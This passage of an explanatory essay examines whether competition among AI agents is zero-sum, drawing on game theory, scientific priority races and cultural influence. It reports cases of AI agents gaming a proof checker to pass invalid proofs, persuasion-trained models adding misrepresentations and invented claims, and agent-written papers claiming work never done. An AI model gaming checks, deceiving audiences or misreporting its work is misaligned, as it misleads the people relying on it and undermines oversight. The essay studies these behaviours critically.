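How slowly the news must travel depends on the details. In another example, a continuing race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If each company knows that the other is rational, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The news would rarely take that long, so secrecy alone would rarely cause a disaster in this example.

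Distrust makes stopping harder. Suppose each company thinks the other may be a type that never stops, and news takes two units of time to arrive. If each thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the companies may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational companies race forever shrinks quickly as trust increases.

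Faster news can even do harm. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news is delayed by three units of time on average, the companies can keep an agreement to stop at the same moment. If the delay is one unit, they can't, because each would rather continue briefly until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. If the delay is half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would follow almost at once.

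The companies in this model can stop but can't slow down, and the calculations include only their own profits. If a disaster would also kill or impoverish people outside the companies, even the 22% risk the companies would accept without rivalry could be far too high for everyone else.

### Populations that learn by copying

In the models above, agents calculate their best choice. In population models, they follow simple rules instead, and rules that earn more become more common because people copy the agents that use them.

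The best-known example is the hawk-dove game. Suppose agents meet in pairs over a prize worth 4, such as an hour on an idle machine. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, for an average of −3.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets, on average | −3 | 4 |
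| A dove gets, on average | 0 | 2 |

If hawks are rare, they mostly meet doves and do well, so they become more common. If they are common, they mostly fight each other and do worse than the doves. When a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) and a dove averages 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4, so the population settles at 40% hawks and everyone averages 1.2. If nobody fought, everyone would average 2. The difference comes from the 16% of meetings in which two hawks fight.

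This result can arise without any agent wanting it. An agent that switches from hawk to dove, or from dove to hawk, earns the same as before, so no single agent can do better by switching.

Making defeat less harmful can lower the agents' average payoff, because more of them fight. If the harm from losing a fight falls from 10 to 5, the share of hawks rises to 80% and the average payoff drops to 0.4. If it falls to 4, everyone fights and the average is 0. Reducing the harm below 4 raises the average again. At 2, everyone still fights but the average is 1. Defeat may do little harm to an AI agent if its owner can restore it from a backup in minutes, but this could lead to so many more fights that the agents would be worse off overall.

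The game leaves out most of what agents could do to avoid fighting. Its agents meet at random, don't remember each other and have only two rules to choose from. Agents that fought only when they had reached the machine first, and gave way otherwise, would never fight one another, and they would average 2 if each arrived first half the time. The game also leaves out the effects on outsiders, such as the owner of a machine that two hawks disable.

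### Language models as players

Researchers can also replace the imaginary players with language models. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2, where each agent's share equalled its share of the bids. With two agents, the payoffs are the same as in a Tullock contest, and the formula predicts that each agent will bid 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the predicted equilibrium.

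In another version, the game lasted ten rounds, and the instructions explained that all the agents would gain if they all bid less. The agents then cut their bids towards 0.1, a level at which each would make a profit of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium. However, the instructions also suggested bidding low as a signal, matching a rival that did the same, and punishing one that took advantage. In larger groups, the agents came close to the best joint result when they could see each other's individual bids, but not when they saw only the total. This could be a serious obstacle to cooperation in a large population, where an agent may know that a server is busy but not which agents are overloading it.

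*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified race between AI companies. In every round, each player chooses safe development, which brings 1 unit of progress, or unsafe development, which brings 1.5. Against the same rival, an unsafe player also earns 1.4 points more per round than a safe one. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are level.

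The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Two players that are always safe earn 59 points each on average. If both are always unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, they earn about 27 each. But a player that stays safe against an always-unsafe rival loses the race and earns about 5. In a population model where successful strategies spread, players choose unsafe development 98% of the time at this level of risk, even though they would earn more than twice as much if they were all safe. The figure is 99% when the maximum risk is 10% and 2% when it is 90%.

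The language models differed widely in how they played. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People in an earlier experiment with the same game averaged 56%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, as the population model predicts. But its 33% average implies that it rarely did so at the middle level, where the population model predicts 98%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, never chose unsafe development when the instructions described a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time when they described a different scenario with the same rules.

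Instructions about character had an even larger effect. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks, the rate of unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, measured separately, had almost no relation to how they played. Such a simulation may therefore reveal more about the wording of the instructions than about competition.

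The models may not have understood the game either. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. More capable models would probably do better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't show that a model understood its position.

Unsafe behaviour did not rise or fall steadily as races grew from three to five players. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding a rival. An unsafe winner risks only its own points, so the game leaves out the shared disaster that is central to *Racing to Ruin*.

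### Copies that act alike

The Tullock formulas and the hawk-dove game assume that contestants decide independently, but copies of one model may not. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the races into 11 patterns and found all 11 among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. In Anthropic's tests, researchers asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into the same failures. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the information they have received, so agents that share all three tend to act alike.

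The hawk-dove game shows how much correlation between agents' choices can matter. Suppose each agent fights 40% of the time. If the agents decide independently, both fight in 16% of meetings and the average payoff is 1.2. If both agents in a pair always make the same choice, they fight in 40% of meetings and the average falls to 0. But agents that knew they would choose alike would have good reason never to fight, and would then get 2 each. In a Tullock contest, such agents could all spend next to nothing and keep the same chances of winning.

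Similarity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the agents take it into account. The agents that betrayed each other simultaneously in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, but apparently they either didn't take their similarity into account or did so unsuccessfully.

Copies may also crowd into the same contest. Suppose 20 agents can each enter one of two contests, each with a $1,000 prize. If ten enter each contest, every agent expects a profit of $10. If all 20 enter the same one, each expects only $2.50, and nobody claims the other prize. Agents that decided independently would rarely all choose the same contest.

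Anthropic also presents the 2.4 million requests that flooded its job queue as a result of similarity. But the Tullock formula predicts a similar flood from agents that have nothing in common. Under the formula, the number of requests an agent sends is inversely proportional to the resources each one takes, and a request takes almost none. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it had no comparison group of agents from different developers. More varied agents would do little to reduce the flood unless similarity caused it.

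Even if agents in real use vary more than these copies did, there may be fewer contestants than agents. In a Tullock contest, an owner gains nothing by dividing the same effort among several agents, because its share of the total effort stays the same. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) starts from such contests to design an auction that bidders can't exploit by inventing extra identities. If one owner runs nine of the ten agents competing for $1,000 and sets their combined budget, the contest has two contestants, and total spending is $500. If the owner instead tells each agent to maximise its own profit, the nine compete with one another as well as with the outsider, and total spending is $900.

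## Is competition in science zero-sum?

Knowledge doesn't run out when people use it. If a team of AI agents works out the shape of a protein and publishes it, a thousand laboratories can use the result at once, including those that were competing to find it. The prizes scientists compete for are scarce. A funding agency has a fixed budget, a leading journal accepts a limited number of papers, and only one team can be first. A contest for these prizes can therefore be close to zero-sum for the contestants and still benefit everyone who uses the research.

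### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only property right in a result is other people's recognition that the scientist produced it. A mathematician can't charge people for using a theorem, so credit takes the place of profit and leads to jobs, grants and prizes.

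The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David later examined how this reward affects the flow of information. Drawing on that work, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the priority rule as an incentive to disclose. A scientist who keeps a discovery secret gets no credit for it and may lose it to a rival.

Before publication, however, the same reward encourages secrecy. A team that shares a promising unfinished result may help a rival finish first, and a team that reports a dead end saves its rivals the trouble of exploring it. Teams that hide their work may unknowingly repeat each other's experiments. Each team also has a reason to publish before it has finished checking its results.

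### What it costs to come second

How hard scientists race should depend on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. Hill and Stein measured this gap in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure before either can see the other's, they must have solved it independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

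The papers that came second got 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. But they were only 2.6% less likely to be published at all, and they received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. If a pair gets 100 citations, Kalai and Kalai's method divides the 56–44 split into a shared part of 50 for each paper and an opposed part of only 6.

Scientists on the losing team also got 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the loss was larger for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%). The split of citations between the two teams depended on reputation as well as speed. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory received only 46% when it beat a well-known one.

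Scientists expect losing to be much more likely and much worse than it is. The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, but judging from the archive it is about 3%. They also expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. Some of the haste and secrecy may therefore come from exaggerated fear, and an agent that used the real figures would have less reason to hurry.

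These figures describe teams that had already finished their work when a rival published. Teams that lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish. They often used the time to solve more structures or study what the protein does, so their work duplicated less of the rival's.

### Haste and quality

Charles Darwin complained that naming species after the first person to describe them encouraged careless work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether the most important problems get the lowest-quality work because they attract the most rivals.

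They estimated each protein structure's potential by predicting its citations using only facts that researchers knew beforehand, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. They measured quality with the archive's own metrics, which show how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential took over two months less to complete than those at the 10th, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

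Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell because important proteins are harder to work with. Accounting for the size of each structure shrank the estimated effect on quality by only 10%. They also studied structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of these groups' structures led to a publication, compared with 83% for other researchers. On proteins of low potential, both kinds of team produced work of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell about two and a half times as steeply among the researchers who competed to publish as in the structural-genomics groups. Because it fell somewhat there too, rivalry may not explain the whole decline.

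A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same conclusion. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that a rival was likely. Those who were told this planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the rest, and to make slightly fewer checks. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed, which ranged from ecology to optics, gave similar answers.

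Haste does little harm if others can add to the result. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 species of bird. If he had published it a year earlier with only 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Improving a protein structure, however, usually requires a new crystal. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful team produces a sharp structure in a year, while a hurried team produces a blurrier one in six months. A second team that wants the sharp version must still spend a year on it, so the two teams take 18 months to do what one could have done in 12.

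Later teams made up most of the quality lost to racing, but an improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because they could not be sure which repeats were attempts to fix a rushed structure, or exactly how much each one cost.

### Agents without careers

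AI agents don't need tenure, and their closest human comparison is the structural-genomics groups, which managed without much of the reward for being first. After collecting their data, these groups released their structures over a year sooner than other researchers did, partly because they rarely waited to write a paper. Their proteins tended to be simpler, but the comparison suggests that scientists will disclose results quickly without a race if someone pays them to.

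However, agents work for principals who may want the credit. An agent told to publish before a rival laboratory has the same reason to cut corners as a young scientist looking for a job. Selection could have a similar effect if laboratories kept only the agents whose papers got into good journals.

AI agents could make rushed work easier to correct. One agent can rerun another's calculation overnight, as long as the first published its code and data. But an agent can't grow a protein crystal faster than the chemistry allows, so the waste in structural biology would persist if agents ran the same experiments.

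### Many agents on the same problems

EinsteinArena is a website where anyone can enter an agent to work on open mathematical problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a leaderboard and a discussion forum. An agent takes first place only if it beats the leader by a set margin, so it can't win by copying the best solution and improving the last decimal place. To register, each agent must solve a small computing puzzle, which takes little computation for one agent but a lot for someone registering thousands.

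Only one competitor can hold first place, but the site publishes the best solutions, and rivals can start from them at once. The priority rule in science similarly gives credit for being first in exchange for disclosure, but here disclosure follows discovery almost immediately.

The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions the number is unknown, and the largest known arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres. Several agents made small improvements to one attempt at 594 in which spheres still overlapped, until another agent found a much better starting point. A different agent, KawaiiCorgi, then reduced the remaining overlaps to almost nothing, noticed that many of the quantities describing the arrangement were close to whole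 numbers, and rounded them. That gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604.

By May 2026, two months after the site opened, the researchers counted new best results on 11 of its 15 problems. Some gains were tiny, such as a bound that fell from 0.380876 to 0.380871. On another problem, they compared the agents' score with an earlier AI system's, but noted that people had found much better solutions than that system had. They did not run isolated agents with the same computing time, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped.

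Sharing can spread bad methods as quickly as good ones. In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post messages publicly or privately, and every proof that an automatic checker accepted went into a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating. In the first 57 minutes they solved 37 problems correctly. Then one agent found a flaw that let invalid proofs pass the checker. Other agents learned of it, mainly through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get invalid proofs accepted for the other 34 problems.

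Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 14 cheated by exploiting it, nine readily and five after hesitating. The other 24 refused and raised objections. Another 62 agents never noticed the flaw, so we cannot tell what they would have done.

Competition helped persuade the hesitant agents to cheat. A problem left the pool as soon as the checker accepted anyone's proof, so an honest agent could do most of the work on a real proof and then lose the problem to a cheat. Rewarding only the first accepted answer is dangerous when the check is weak, because a false answer usually takes less time to produce. The cheating also harmed anyone who wanted the mathematics, since problems that nobody had really solved disappeared from the pool. The objectors couldn't prevent this because nobody was reading their reports during the experiment, and they couldn't dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

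*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes that agents record their methods, settings and intermediate results on a shared board, and that when one agent reproduces another's result, both receive a reward. The reward would give agents a reason to document their own work and test one another's. The shared record should also stop large numbers of agents from wasting computing time on the same experiment.

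Oyama and colleagues have not yet reported any trials, and they point out ways to abuse the scheme. Agents could submit fabricated results in bulk, or an agent could collude with its checker. Even honest checks would be weaker if both agents ran the same model, because the agents might make the same mistake.

### Competition for reviewers

Most scientific papers can't be checked by a program, so journals and conferences rely on reviewers, usually other scientists, who have limited time. In a Tullock contest, contestants put in more effort when effort becomes easier. In science, that extra effort produces more papers that other people have to read.

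Competition for journal places was growing long before AI could write papers. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, cites figures for the five leading economics journals, where yearly submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s and the share of papers accepted fell from about 15% to 6%. The average published paper also became nearly three times as long, so authors were doing more work even though the journals published slightly fewer papers.

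Papers written by agents could make reviewers' work much harder. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to list what a successful follow-up would have to contain. Nine AI agents then each wrote a paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' requirements, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

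Papers by GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of the 15 topics, while six of the nine agents failed it every time. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the automatic judge, so it graded its own papers along with the others.

The judge took 28 minutes per paper on average, while an agent took over 14 hours to write one. This suggests that automatic checks could keep up with the number of papers agents write. But the judge had each agent's code and records and the scientist's list of conditions. A human reviewer often has little more than the paper, and Lee and colleagues found that the agents readily produced work that looked like a real follow-up.

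A flood of bad papers can do serious damage even if reviewers remain as careful as before. Suppose they accept 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If authors submit 100 of each, reviewers accept 90 good papers and 10 bad ones. If agents add another 900 bad papers, reviewers have 1,100 papers to read instead of 200. They accept 100 bad papers along with the same 90 good ones, so more than half of the accepted papers are bad. This harms readers and honest authors, who did not start the contest.

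### More output for the same places

AI can make all competitors more productive without improving anyone's chances of winning. Wang studies this with a mathematical model of research assistants who work for professors before applying for a PhD. They accept low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter that will help them win one of a fixed number of PhD places.

Suppose 100 assistants apply for 20 places, and universities choose at random among those with an impressive piece of research. If 25 assistants have one, each of them has an 80% chance of a place. If AI tools raise that number to 50, the chance falls to 40%, because universities still admit only 20 people. An assistant who would have stood out before must now do more to have the same chance. Wang shows that assistants can end up worse off as a group even though each produces more.

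The universities may also become worse at choosing whom to hire. If AI lets an assistant produce polished routine work with little thought, a professor learns less about the assistant's ability from that work. Wang calls this "effort laundering" and expects professors to rely more on original ideas and on work they have watched being done. Wang derives these predictions from a model and does not test them against hiring data.

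Extra research can still be valuable when the number of places is fixed. If AI helps every assistant analyse data faster, useful findings may appear sooner and benefit their readers, even though no assistant moves up in rank. Similarly, if laboratories use agents to compete for a fixed pool of grants, their chances of winning one might not change, but patients could still benefit from a drug that one of the laboratories discovered.

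### When the knowledge is worth the race

Suppose a discovery is worth $10 million to society, and each team looking for it spends $1 million and has a 30% chance of success. The value of the race, and so the number of teams it should have, depends on whether the teams' chances are independent or they all try the same approach and succeed or fail together.

| Number of teams | Chance of discovery, independent attempts | Net gain, independent attempts | Net gain, identical attempts |
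|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 | 51% | $3.1 million | $1.0 million |
| 4 | 76% | $3.6 million | −$1.0 million |
| 9 | 96% | $0.6 million | −$6.0 million |

If the teams' attempts are independent, four teams are best. A fifth would raise the chance of a discovery by about 7 percentage points, which is worth $0.7 million, less than the team costs. But each team cares about its own chance of winning. If the first to succeed receives the full $10 million, nine teams can enter and still expect to cover their costs, and those costs use up most of the gain (rent dissipation). If the winner receives only $4 million, no more than two teams will enter, which is too few. A race for credit can therefore attract too much effort or too little, depending on how the reward compares with the value of the discovery.

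If a second team makes the same attempt as the first, its work is wasted. Likewise, if a hundred copies of one AI model all try the same proof, the other ninety-nine add almost nothing to the first. Agents that try different methods, or that can see which methods have already failed, may be worth their cost.

The table leaves out false results and the value of getting an answer sooner. A race looks better if an early answer saves lives, and worse if other researchers spend years building on a mistake. Much therefore depends on how easily others can check a result. On EinsteinArena, any agent can run the scoring program, so a hurried error does little harm. In structural biology, replacing a poor structure costs about $120,000, and a race among agents to solve important proteins could waste as much as the race among human researchers has.

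## Is competition for cultural influence zero-sum?

People who want cultural influence may want others to spend time on their work, to rank it above rival work, or to adopt its ideas. They can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a novelist can have many readers and no prestige, and an anonymous joke can spread around the world without making its author famous. AI agents that write, post and recommend things for their principals could compete for all three.

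### Attention, status and ideas

The number of hours people can spend paying attention is nearly fixed. They can move an hour from housework to films, or listen to a podcast while driving, but they can't stay awake much longer than they already do. If a million people spend an hour on one video, no other video gets those million hours. The contest among video makers for viewing hours is therefore close to zero-sum.

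Status is a positional good, so a song can reach the top of a chart only by displacing another song. People can ease this rivalry by keeping more rankings. A fiddler who will never enter the national chart may still be the best-known musician in the county, which helps if the fiddler cares about local status.

Ideas can spread without displacing each other. A person can learn a new recipe without anyone else losing it, and two recipes can both become popular. Some ideas do exclude each other, as when a country has to choose which side of the road to drive on. Some ideas also harm the people who adopt them, so the spread of an idea isn't always a benefit.

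### Fixed hours, changing value

A contest for attention can make people's hours more or less worthwhile without changing the number of hours. If two bands compete by writing better songs, their fans enjoy the same hour of listening more. Clutter has the opposite effect. Suppose a reader has an hour and needs one minute to judge whether an article is good and another ten to read a good one. If half of all articles are good, the reader checks two, on average, for each one worth reading and finishes five good articles. If a flood of poor articles cuts the good share to 5%, the reader checks 20 for each good one and finishes only two.

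*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from a public archive and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

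This figure includes pages whose owners used a chatbot to fix the grammar, so it doesn't measure clutter. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses and personal sites. People probably spend more time per page on well-known sites, so AI text likely takes up a smaller share of their reading time than of pages.

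Scholars also disagree about whether mass-produced AI content, often called slop, has any value of its own. In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) criticise an earlier paper on slop's social function and aesthetic value for neglecting the technical and social context that produces it.

### Models trained to win an audience

Contestants can also win attention by deceiving people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, candidate biography or news article they were given.

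The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or story, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou's first training method trained a model on the messages that most of the audience chose. Their second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

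All figures in this table are percentages. An untrained model wins 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
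| Elections: contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media: contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

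Harmful content increased on every measure except disinformation in Llama's social media posts. In one election example, the untrained model's text called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions' text attacked the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

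El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five extra sales pitches. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from two models.

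The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so it would count a true figure from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a lie that contained no number. The populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might also use.

Deception probably explains only a small part of the trained models' success. Llama won about 60 more of 1,024 sales contests than it would have by chance, but only two or three more of its pitches contained misrepresentations. Its social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, though the audience may have liked exaggerations that the checks missed.

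Each of these contests is zero-sum for the two writers, because the audience has to choose one of them. If all sellers trained their models the same way, each would go back to winning half the time on average. The sellers would then have gained nothing from the training, and any extra false claims would harm customers.

### Would real audiences respond in the same way?

El and Zou tested one of their results on people by showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

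This test covered only sales, and nobody spent any money. The simulated customers never found out whether a pitch was true. A real customer who ordered a watch case because the pitch said it was silicone could return it and leave a bad review if it turned out to be plastic. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

Some of the simulated characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, were also odd stand-ins for the public. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average disinformation in speeches didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

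Later experiments with different set-ups mostly support the idea that rewarding persuasion encourages dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's historical criminal court, using a fixed list of evidence. The juror was another language model, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six during training.

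The prosecutor had no opponent, so a model doesn't need a rival to learn to deceive. A company with no competitors could also end up with a deceptive model by training it only to sell. Competition adds a penalty for stopping the deception, since an honest seller may lose customers to a dishonest one.

Wei and colleagues also found that logical argument and other honest approaches were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. They achieved the best balance between honesty and persuasion by describing acceptable methods to the model, training it on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest ones. *Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly reports that agents can win honestly, but that deceptive strategies transfer better between competitive settings.

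The effect may depend on how much training a model gets. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), brief training that favoured a business's interests raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

### How agents settle on a convention

Influence also includes setting conventions that others follow, such as the words they use or the format in which they exchange files. Suppose the agents of two firms are choosing a file format, and each firm gets 8 if they agree on one, plus 2 if the format is its own. The payoffs are 10 and 8 if they choose the first firm's format, 8 and 10 if they choose the second's, and 0 each if they can't agree. By Kalai and Kalai's method, the shared part is 9 under either format, and the opposed part is only 1. A firm that accepts the other's format gets 2 less than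 it would with its own, but it still gets 8 more than it would without an agreement.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how agents agree on a convention when they have no stake in which one wins. In most of their tests, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. The agents remembered their last five meetings but didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

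With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter, in three cases by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1, an agent that matched its first partner kept its letter 99% of the time, and one that didn't match switched 97% of the time. A letter that got slightly ahead therefore produced more matches, so more agents adopted it.

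The groups favoured certain letters even when single agents had no clear preference. In the two-letter version, new Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M almost equally often. But after two failed meetings, agents that had played M then Q chose M 85% of the time, while agents that had played Q then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed groups towards M. Developers who tested agents one at a time could miss this tendency.

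### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The rest of the group switched once these committed agents made up a large enough share, which ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. With Llama 3.1, groups that began with the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

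A failed campaign can be worse for the group than a successful one. Suppose a tenth of the agents always use another letter and the rest never adopt it. About 18% of meetings then fail, and the average payoff falls from 100 to 73. If the whole group switched, everyone's payoff would return to 100.

Larger groups may be more predictable. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that as populations of agents grow, the minority needed to overturn a convention approaches the size that a simple mathematical model predicts.

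In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; a version was published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and got no reward for agreeing.

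Nearly all the models followed one formula. The chance that an agent chooses the first of two options is ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 60% favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, an agent has a 69% chance of choosing that option, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55%, and the majority shrinks. The threshold between the two cases is a β of 1.

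Complete agreement is harder to reach. When β is 2, the majority settles at about 98%, which leaves around 20 dissenters in a group of 1,000. In a small group, the last dissenter soon switches by chance. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that complete agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Groups could readily agree up to a size of about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

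The experiment had no committed minority, but one can be added to the formula. Overturning a convention in a very large group would then take a committed minority of about 16% if β were 2, and about 28% if β were 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. A higher β means that agents follow the crowd more closely, which makes them harder for a minority to sway.

These figures vary less than those of Ashery and colleagues, partly because De Marzo and colleagues kept swapping the options' names to cancel out any bias towards one of them. That didn't work when the options were "yes" and "no", because the models were too strongly biased towards "yes". Real conventions have meanings, so such biases could matter a great deal outside the laboratory. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that conformity alone could lead individually well-aligned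 agents to a bad collective choice.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026, admits only AI agents as members, though people can watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Agents can vote for each other's posts and earn a reputation score.

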